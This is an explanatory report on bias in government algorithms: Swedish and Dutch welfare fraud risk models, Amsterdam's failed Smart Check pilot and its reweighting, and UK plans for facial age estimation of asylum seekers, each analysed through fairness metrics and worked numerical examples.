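The copied data sets show that the model gave the same person a higher score for being a woman, and this narrower finding does not depend on outcomes. Even if women as a group had more violations, a woman with a spotless record would still have faced a higher risk of investigation because of other women's violations. The test also shows that poor Dutch raised the score, but not whether the city could have justified using language skills. That depends on how well they predicted violations and whether something less harmful would have worked as well.

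### Sweden: the outcomes without the model

Sweden's temporary parental benefit pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. According to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), a memo by the Social Insurance Agency, parents declare on their honour that the child is ill, and checking every claim is neither affordable nor possible. To choose which claims to check, the agency used a machine-learning model from 2013 that gave applicants risk scores, and it referred the highest-scoring applicants to investigators who look for deliberate fraud.

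Over three years, the agency refused almost every request for information about the model, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it. As a test, Lighthouse Reports (2024) asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency refused those too. The journalists eventually got data from the ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency. The ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency had rejected that conclusion.

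The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and record whether each investigation found a mistake in the application. The model had selected 5,082 of them. The agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random, so their results show how often each group makes mistakes overall, which is the kind of evidence Rotterdam had withheld.

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used the random cases to estimate false positive rates. About 978,000 people applied for the benefit that year. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the journalists estimated that about 430,000 applicants were men. They multiplied this number by the share of men in the random sample who had made no mistake, to estimate how many male applicants had made none. The false positive rate for men was the number of wrongly flagged men divided by this estimate. The journalists did the same for the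 other groups. The table shows how many times higher each figure was for the group named first.

| Comparison | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

In these data, a person has a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad. The ratios are large, but the model selected only about one applicant in 200, so the chance of a wrongful investigation in any year was small in every group.

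The case is clearest for women. The random sample showed that they made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in base rates cannot explain why the model selected them over 1.5 times as often. The model's flags were also slightly less likely to be right for women. The random sample is fairly small, and at a mistake rate of around 20% it could miss a difference between the sexes of up to about five percentage points. But older evidence also suggests that women were not the greater risk. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) reports a randomised experiment from 2006 in which 19% of women's use of the benefit was unjustified, compared with 28% of men's.

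Nobody outside the agency can explain the disparity, because the agency disclosed neither the code nor the inputs. Sex may have been an input, or the model may have used something correlated with sex, such as lower pay. A counterfactual test like the one used in Rotterdam could have distinguished between these explanations. The data also came in separate tables for sex, background, education and income that the journalists could not link, so they had no figure for migrant mothers, the group that fared worst in Rotterdam.

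### Why the model was more often right about the people it wronged most

For parents with a foreign background the figures seem to conflict. Honest parents in this group were 2.4 times as likely as honest parents with a Swedish background to face an investigation, yet the model's flags were 1.20 times as likely to be correct for them. Invented numbers that match the published ratios show how both can be true:

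| | Swedish background | Foreign background |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Applicants with a mistake | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| Applicants without a mistake | 84,000 | 70,000 |
| People flagged | 400 | 1,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 400 |
| Precision | 50% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.24% | 0.57% |

The model flags far more people with a foreign background than without one. Its flags are more often correct for this group, but it still wrongly flags twice as many of them. Because the group also has fewer honest applicants, an honest applicant with a foreign background is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

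Someone defending the model would point to precision, the share of flagged cases in which investigators find a mistake. That share is higher for parents with a foreign background than for other parents, so it is hard to argue that the model flags this group without reason. Lighthouse Reports notes that governments often prefer this measure, and the Swedish agency based its own fairness check on a version of it. Critics focus on the honest parents, who do not benefit when the model is right about someone else.

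The random sample helps to decide between these positions. It showed that people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those the model flagged than of those who actually made mistakes. In the invented example, they account for 65% of the mistakes and 71% of the flags. A difference in base rates can therefore explain only part of the burden on them. Parents with a Swedish background who had made a mistake were also more likely to go unflagged.

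The agency could have reduced the burden on people with a foreign background by setting a higher threshold for them. But this would probably have widened the gap in precision, because only those with the highest scores would be investigated. Selecting fewer women, by contrast, would have brought both the burden and precision closer to equality.

### The agency's own fairness check

After the ISF's criticism, the agency designed a procedure to ensure equal treatment. The agency confirmed that it uses it but would not disclose any results or how often it had used the procedure. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of the procedure and applied it to the 2017 data.

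The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people whom the model selected. The model fails this test for the group if the share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If the model passes, the agency does no further tests for that group. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of all selected people with its share of the correct selections, and a difference of more than 10 percentage points counts as a failure. The agency's lawyers then decide whether it can use the model anyway.

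Only the result for higher education failed the first comparison, and every group passed the later one. The agency would therefore have approved a model that was over 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, even though women made no more mistakes than men.

The limits are lenient. Women were 56% of the random sample, and if they were selected at 1.5 times the men's rate, they would make up about 66% of the people selected, a rise of only 10 points. The check would have failed only if men's share had halved from 44% to 22%, with three or four women under investigation for every man. The limit on doubling also allows large disparities. A group that makes up a fifth of applicants and is 2.5 times as likely to be selected as everyone else would make up 38% of selections, which is still less than double its share of applicants.

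The later comparison would miss even large differences in how often the flags are correct. If two-thirds of the selected people are women, it detects a problem only when flags on men are correct at least about 1.5 times as often as flags on women. For a small minority, it cannot detect a problem at all. If a group makes up 8% of the people selected and every one of those selections is wrong, its share of the correct selections is zero. The difference is eight points, which still passes.

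Neither step measures how often honest people are investigated. The check also covers only one trait at a time, so it would miss a disadvantage that affected mainly migrant women. A better version would have compared women directly with men, used the random sample to estimate false positive rates, and tested combinations of traits.

### Whether an investigation is a disadvantage

The agency did not dispute the journalists' figures. Anders Viseth, who oversees the model, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also said that people entitled to the benefit receive it whether or not the model flags them.

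This defence covers only the outcome of the investigation. Even if the investigator correctly decides whether the parent made a mistake, the parent has already been through the investigation. The agency delays payments while it investigates, and Lighthouse Reports found parents left without money for basic needs. In the Dutch childcare case, the data protection regulator treated a higher chance of a manual check as a disadvantage in itself. The Swedish agency refused to explain why it had created an equal treatment procedure if investigations disadvantage nobody, saying only that it had considered this "appropriate".

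A human decision does not guarantee a fair result either, as the evidence from child protection shows in more detail. The agency acknowledged in 2026 that people tend to trust a system's output and follow it uncritically.

The agency's better argument is that it must stop incorrect payments and that its models find more of them than random selection does. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) of this benefit each year, including 800 million to parents who cheated on purpose. The estimate of deliberate fraud is weak. Case workers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of a random sample of applications. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated the parents' intentions. This rule classed nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraudulent. With a limit of four days, the share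 would have been just over 6%.

Few cases ended in a conviction. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and reported 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes for 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Intent is hard to prove, so low conviction rates do not show that parents were honest. But an agency that justifies intrusive checks by the scale of fraud needs a better estimate of fraud than a count of incorrectly claimed days.

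### The regulator's inquiry and what followed

In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry, citing the article by Lighthouse Reports among its reasons. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked the agency how it selected parents for checks, whose data it used, how long it kept them and whether it had assessed the risks to data protection. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had stopped just over a month earlier.

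IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), issued on 18 November, closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. IMY reasoned that the processing it had meant to examine had stopped and that the agency had no current plans to resume it. In a similar situation, the Dutch regulator, by contrast, ruled on the use of nationality in the childcare model almost two years after the tax authority had removed that indicator, and later imposed a fine. Parents whom the Swedish model had wrongly selected got neither a finding they could use in a claim nor an explanation of how it had chosen them.

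The timing suggests that the inquiry contributed to the withdrawal, but the agency gave other reasons. *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that a spokesperson told Computer Weekly the agency had stopped using the model in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation. Employers also now send the agency data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate, so it can check whether a parent was away from work on the days claimed. This check is based on what the parent did, unlike a risk score, which is based on how much the parent resembles people who made mistakes in the past. However, an absence from work does not prove that the child was ill.

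The agency still uses risk profiles. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (March 2026), a report to the government, describes one for finding sickness benefit claimants whose employer paid them for the same period. It also describes a pilot project aimed at the 8% who, by the agency's estimate, account for 80% of deliberately incorrect payments. The agency now assesses the risk of discrimination before it starts using an AI system that could affect claimants in this way.

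Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined such safeguards at seven authorities in *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026). It found that the Social Insurance Agency screens its selection profiles in advance and removes or adjusts indicators that could lead to discrimination, although the agency sometimes finds this hard to judge because there are few court rulings. It also found that the authorities seldom check afterwards how their decisions affect different groups. Screening can catch an obvious indicator such as nationality, but it took a comparison of outcomes with a random sample to find the disadvantage to women in the Swedish data.

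Sweden's Equality Ombudsman can supervise the Social Insurance Agency but works mainly from complaints. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, found that none of the complaints about ethnic discrimination in official decisions had led to consequences for the authorities it audited. A parent who does not know that a model selected her has little reason to complain. The auditors recommended that the ombudsman consider acting without an individual victim, and that the authorities regularly check their own decisions for ethnic discrimination.

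The data protection authority expects more inquiries like the one it closed. In an April 2026 speech, its director general, Eric Leijonram (2026), warned that if officials trust an AI system's suggestions too much, the risks become almost as great as when the system decides alone.

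## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city tested the model before it could affect anyone, tried to repair the bias it found, and stopped the project in November 2023 when the repair did not last. Rotterdam, by contrast, never used its own script for finding bias, and the Swedish agency's fairness check was too lenient to find any.

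In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser reported by the Pulitzer Center. The Smart Check model would take over the caseworker's first selection. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents in debt collection.

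### Inputs, model and training data

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes, but they knew that some of the remaining inputs might also be proxies.

Amsterdam chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each input, such as how much each extra address adds to the score, and then adds up the values. It can also learn curves for pairs of inputs. Staff can therefore see which inputs pushed an application over the threshold. This was much harder with Rotterdam's model, because the effect of one trait depended on many others. But staff cannot tell from the curves whether an input is a proxy for another trait. For example, the curve for addresses looks the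 same whether or not migrants move house more often than other applicants.

The model was trained on data from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that past bias would carry over into the model.

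Employees would review a flagged application before it could be refused, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public government register. One enforcement employee would check whether the application really needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third, from another department, would decide.

### One model, four measures

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that model's results on four measures:

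| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants, so the model treated them worse on this measure. Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the other measures. Their false positive share was 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, and their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

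These percentages mean that of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the data, about 470 had an application worth investigating, and the model wrongly flagged 137 of the other 530. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, about 597 had such an application, and the model wrongly flagged 177 of the other 403. With base rates that far apart, no imperfect model could be equal on every measure, as the incompatibility proof shows. But the base rates depend on the city's subjective label, so part of the difference may come from how staff judged non-Dutch applicants.

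Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it protects non-Dutch applicants less than it appears to. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, then with the base rates above, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 37% for a non-Dutch applicant in the same position.

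The first model failed even by the city's own measure. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

The journalists could check these results only with the city's help, because European data protection law barred the city from handing over applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that they sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals, so the journalists had to place some trust in the city. The city could not reproduce its original division into training and test data, and its new figures for the repaired model differed slightly from those in its own bias report, but the differences did not alter the overall findings.

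### How reweighting works

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they turned to reweighting. This method leaves every record and label as it is but makes some records count for more than others in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the usual formula:

weight = (group's share of all records × label's share of all records) / share of records with both

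The top of the fraction is the share expected if group and label were unrelated. In an invented set of 1,000 training records, 600 are from people with a Western nationality and 400 from people with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 240 people in each group as worth investigating, which is 40% of the Western group and 60% of the non-Western group. Overall, 48% of the records have that label, so if label and nationality were unrelated, 288 people in the Western group would have it. The 240 who do each get a weight of 288/240, or 1.2.

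| | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 288 | 1.20 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 208 | 1.30 |

After weighting, 48% of each group counts as worth investigating. During training, a mistake about a non-Western applicant with nothing to investigate counts 1.3 times as much as an ordinary mistake, so the model becomes less likely to make such mistakes. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. Smart Check did not receive nationality as an input, so the weights could affect its predictions only through inputs that correlate with nationality. The developers still needed each person's nationality to calculate the weights and test the result.

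In the tests that followed, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. Men were still disadvantaged because the city had not tried to correct that bias. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

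The same reweighting increased bias on other measures. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city did not notice the change for parents because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Amsterdam had changed the weights without giving the model better information, so it mostly moved errors from some people to others. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow three of the four gaps in the table at once, and a more accurate model could narrow all four. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

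Ionescu and colleagues show the same shift in 3,000 rounds of simulated data. In one set-up, a minority made up a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Reweighting lowered the share of the minority whom the model flagged from 12.6% to 11.1%. When the majority had the higher base rate instead, reweighting raised the share of the minority flagged from 4.7% to 6.4%. The changes were largest for small groups in both directions, because reweighting pulls each group towards an overall average that depends mostly on the larger group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift. These simulated models used group membership as an input, which Smart Check did not, so the effects may have been a different size in Smart Check.

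Whether such a shift is fair depends on how accurate the labels were. If Amsterdam's staff had been too quick to label non-Western applicants' cases as worth investigating, reweighting partly corrected their error. If the labels were accurate, reweighting made the model underestimate one group's risk and overestimate another's. The city had no independent record to check the labels against.

### The live pilot

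In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and applicants it flagged now went to investigators. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's bias. The city had built it to send fewer people to investigators, but it flagged more than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

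The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' conflicting finding on false positives is better supported, because they published the totals behind it and the city's summary gives no figures. The model could not be compared directly with caseworkers over the same months because it had fully replaced their selection.

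### Why the repair did not hold

The extra investigations, the easier result to explain, probably came from a threshold that was too low. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the welfare population, so the model's scores would be much too high for real applicants. If half the training cases were investigation-worthy and the true share among applicants was 7%, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of only about 9% (odds of 0.56 to 0.44, multiplied by 7/93). The true share is unknown, but false positives became much more common relative to false negatives in the pilot, which is consistent with a threshold that is too low. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

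Neither a low threshold nor the reweighting easily explains why the bias changed direction. The city had already applied the reweighting when the model passed the earlier tests. Nobody had corrected the model for sex, but it went from disadvantaging men just before the pilot to disadvantaging women during it. Something other than the reweighting must have changed, or the difference arose by chance.

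One possibility is that the applicants were different. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that if base rates change but people with the same outcome in the same group still look the same to the model, false positive rates do not change, while the share of people flagged and the precision can. Amsterdam's chosen measure, the false positive share, could also change even if the model's error rates did not, because it depends on how many people in the group have nothing to investigate.

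But a general fall in base rates would probably have pushed the nationality gap the other way. In the example with an equal false positive share of 15%, the false positive rates were 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates stayed the same while the share of investigation-worthy applications fell to 7% in both groups, the false positive shares would become 26% and 35%, and non-Dutch applicants would again be worse off. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were worse off. Some other change in who applied, or in how staff judged the flagged applications, could have caused the reversal, but totals by group are not enough to tell whether it did.

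Chance could also plausibly explain the gap between women and men. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied during the pilot. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and its rate for women was 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in 200. The pilot was large enough to raise concern about bias, but perhaps too small to establish its direction for every group.

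Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine it. A longer pilot would have reduced the role of chance, but it would have put real applicants at risk in the meantime. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. By the city's rough estimate, the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

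### The people it would have scored

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. But after two more meetings, the council advised in March 2022 that the experiment should stop because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

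The council argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also called the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% figure understates what it might have found. But it would still have profiled every applicant to find the small share who committed fraud.

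In response to the consultation, the developers cut the number of inputs and removed age, but they continued the project against the council's main advice. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, also considered the project wrong in principle. He questioned whether the city may use past data to judge what people will do, and warned that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background at a disadvantage. The city gave journalists separate totals for sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, so they could not use them to check his warning about migrant women. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment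 and the city had not shown that it needed the model. He suggested using such technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

A successful pilot would not have answered these objections. The alderman's narrower reason for stopping was that he could not rule out discrimination by this model, which leaves open whether the city could ever justify a better one. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has said that Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

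### Bias among the caseworkers

Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. The first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. After reweighting, it looked fairer than the caseworkers, but in the pilot it disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had.

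The city's own staff decided which flags were wrong, which weakens the comparison. If investigators examined non-Dutch applicants' papers more closely, they would have found more errors in them and counted fewer of the flags on those applicants as mistakes. The apparent bias against Dutch nationals could then partly reflect stricter treatment of non-Dutch applicants.

Even so, stopping the pilot did not give women a fair process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said the city was going back to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this, but she did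 not see it as a reason to add a model.

A model is easier to measure and correct than caseworkers' habits, because a city can test it on thousands of old applications before using it and change one threshold for everyone at once. As in Sweden, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that caseworkers treat people equally. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, reports 301 complaints over three years about how staff in the work and income department treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had "discrimination" in the description of their subject.

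In the same letter the city accepted that it could not fully prevent bias, because everyone has it. It planned a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

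## Estimating the age of young asylum seekers from a photograph

Age-estimation errors are easier to count than Smart Check's wrong flags, which Amsterdam could never identify with certainty because its own staff judged them. Everyone has a true date of birth, so a tester can run age-estimation software on photographs of people with passports and count how often it classifies a child as an adult. But the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use such software from 2027 on young asylum seekers who have no documents, and their faces and photographs may differ from those in the tests.

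### What depends on the decision

In the year to March 2026, 6,420 asylum seekers had their ages assessed by officials for the first time, according to the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026). From 2010 to 2020, officials assessed between 300 and 1,200 a year. Most of the people assessed say they are under 18 but have no credible document to prove it.

An immigration officer who doubts a new arrival's claim to be a child makes an "initial age decision" based on the person's appearance and demeanour. Unless the person admits to being an adult, officers may treat them as one only if two officers independently conclude that the person very strongly appears to be "significantly over 18". If officers still have doubts but this threshold is not met, the person goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers assess their age more fully, which can take six to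 eight weeks.

A child wrongly judged to be an adult can end up sharing a bedroom with adult strangers, and can be detained and forcibly removed, as Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* describes. The child also loses safeguards in the asylum claim, such as having a responsible adult at the interview. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) adds that the initial decision cannot be appealed, only challenged through judicial review. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, reasoning that people should challenge individual mistakes rather than the policy as a whole. Such a challenge is hard for a teenager who has just arrived by boat and usually has no lawyer yet.

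The Home Office mistakenly detained 94 children as adults between August 2025 and May 2026 under a returns agreement with France that excludes children, according to Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme*. They made up 31% of the 304 people whose age was in dispute, and some waited weeks in detention for a decision.

Mistaking an adult for a child also matters, because the adult may then live in a children's home or sit in a classroom with 15-year-olds. Of the people first assessed in the year to March 2026, 43% were adults according to their latest recorded date of birth. The Home Office therefore has good reason to check ages, and any method that protects more children will accept more adults as children unless it is also more accurate.

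### From a photograph to an age

Developers train the software on a very large set of photographs of people of known age. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and learns which patterns go with which ages. It then converts a new photograph in the same way and estimates the person's age within seconds. Unlike face recognition, it does not identify the person.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average difference in years between estimated and true age. It doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If the software puts one 17-year-old at 15 and another at 19, its mean absolute error is two years, even though its average estimate is right. If it puts both at 19, the mean absolute error is still two years, but the software now systematically overestimates age, which is far more dangerous for a child at the border.

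Suppose the software's estimates for people of the same age form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so about two-thirds of them fall within 2.5 years of the average estimate. If the average estimate is correct, 34% of people aged exactly 17 would be estimated to be 18 or over, because 18 is only 0.4 standard deviations above the average (1 divided by 2.5). If the software instead overestimates by one year on average, that share rises to half.

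The Home Office could reduce the number of children wrongly classed as adults by raising the cut-off, or "challenge age", so that the software counts people as possible children unless it estimates that they are well over 18. Shops that sell alcohol often use a challenge age of 25.

| | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds taken for adults, no overestimation | 34% | 5% |
| 17-year-olds taken for adults, one year of overestimation | 50% | 12% |
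| 19-year-olds who pass as possible children, no overestimation | 34% | 79% |

The higher cut-off protects most of the 17-year-olds, but it makes the software nearly useless for identifying 19-year-olds as adults. The number of adults who pass as children would depend on their ages. A 30-year-old would almost never pass at either cut-off, but an officer would seldom need software to see that a 30-year-old is an adult.

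The invented figures are close to what the best products achieve. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to its plans, gives an error margin of around 2.5 years for the top systems between the ages of 16 and 18. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, interprets this as a mean absolute error. If so, a system that does not overestimate ages on average would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 years and would classify 37% of 17-year-olds as adults at a cut-off of 18. Yoti, another supplier, reports a smaller mean error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, but this is the company's own figure and does not come from asylum seekers.

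### The Home Office's own test

In April 2025 civil servants in the Home Office's biometrics programme finished testing seven commercial age-estimation products. The department refused a freedom of information request for the results, saying it needed a "safe space" for debate, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy. The civil servants tested the products on 2.5 million images from immigration records, mostly photographs from visa and residence permit files. A smaller subset showed asylum seekers, and only about 500 people had photographs taken at their first encounter with officials, which is when officers would use the software.

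Most of the published findings concern the best of the seven products, which the leaked document does not name. On average, it estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18, and it was less accurate for girls and women. The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) adds that its estimate for someone aged 17.5 fell outside the range of 14 to 22.5 in one case in 20.

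That range runs from 3.5 years below the true age to five years above it. If the errors form a bell curve and are equally likely to fall above the range as below it, the average estimate for someone aged 17.5 is about 18.25, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 years. The best product would then classify about 55% of these teenagers as adults at a cut-off of 18, and about 10% at a cut-off of 21.

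The average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls under 18 from the region it was 4.6 years. The journalists point out that an error of this size could make a girl of 13 or 14 appear to be an adult. The 4.6 years is an average for all girls under 18 and does not separate overestimates from underestimates, but the product tended to overestimate minors' ages, so much of the error was probably upward. If all of it was upward and the error was the same at every age, the average estimate for a 17-year-old girl would be 21.6, and even a cut-off of 21 would fail to protect most girls of her age.

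In 2025, officials questioned the age of 2,331 people from sub-Saharan Africa, who made up 36% of all such cases, more than any other region. Officers would therefore use the software most often on the people for whom it is least accurate.

The software would probably be less accurate at the border than it was in the test. Visa photographs are usually sharp and well lit, while the pictures taken at first encounter were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The civil servants also found signs that "temporary aging" from trauma and the stress of travel reduced accuracy, according to WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*. They could not tell whether the photographs or the people's condition mattered more. They had only about 500 such people, of all ages and origins, so they could have learned very little about, for example, 17-year-old Eritrean girls.

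### The US data on Cognitec's product

In May 2026 the Home Office announced that the software would come from Cognitec Systems, a company in Dresden. Cognitec's product was one of the seven in the earlier test, but it is not known whether it was the best. The public evidence on it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests such products on official photographs. NIST (2026) published results for a version that Cognitec submitted on 30 April.

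Two of the agency's four image collections are especially relevant. Staff at US immigration offices took the "application" photographs during interviews, against a plain background and without glasses. Border officers took the "border" photographs with a webcam, and these often show a turned head or a badly lit face. According to NIST, there are about 1.05 million application images of 802,000 people and 2.7 million border images of 633,000 people. These totals cover all ages, but the error rates for children are based only on the 16-year-olds.

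Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind the agency's charts. At a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's product classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in the application photographs and nearly 70% in the border photographs. (Jha attributes the higher figure to the leaked Home Office test, but it comes from the US data.) The agency publishes these rates only for ages 16 and 25, not for 17-year-olds, who are closer to the cut-off and would probably be misclassified more often.

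Poor photographs also weaken the protection that a higher cut-off gives. If a product wrongly classes 70% of 16-year-olds as adults at a cut-off of 18, and its estimates have the standard deviation of 2.5 years used in the invented example, it overestimates their ages by more than three years on average. A cut-off of 21 would still class about a quarter of them as adults. The Home Office would have to set its cut-off using photographs taken in the conditions in which its officers work, and it has few such photographs.

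Region of birth made a large difference too. Cognitec's product wrongly classified more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults, but less than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. Different base rates cannot explain this gap, because all these teenagers were 16. In the dispute over COMPAS, by contrast, unequal reoffending rates explained part of the gap in errors. The comparison between West Africans and Eastern Europeans applies less directly to the UK, where most of the Africans arriving by small boat come from Eritrea and Sudan. The agency counts Sudan as part of East Africa, and its list of countries does not include Eritrea.

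Sex had no consistent effect. Boys were more likely than girls to be taken for adults in the border photographs, but the reverse was true in the application photographs. The evidence that the software is worse for girls therefore comes mainly from the Home Office's own test and from the US agency's wider finding, cited in the Home Office guide, that error rates are almost always higher for female faces.

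The journalists also found that a higher cut-off widens the relative gap between regions. At 18 a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be taken for an adult, and at 24 more than ten times as likely. A simple model produces almost the same ratios. Suppose the estimates for both groups have a standard deviation of 2.5 years, but are right on average for Eastern Europeans and two years too high for West Africans:

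| 16-year-olds taken for adults, per 1,000 | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern European | 212 | 0.7 |
| West African | 500 | 8 |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 12 |

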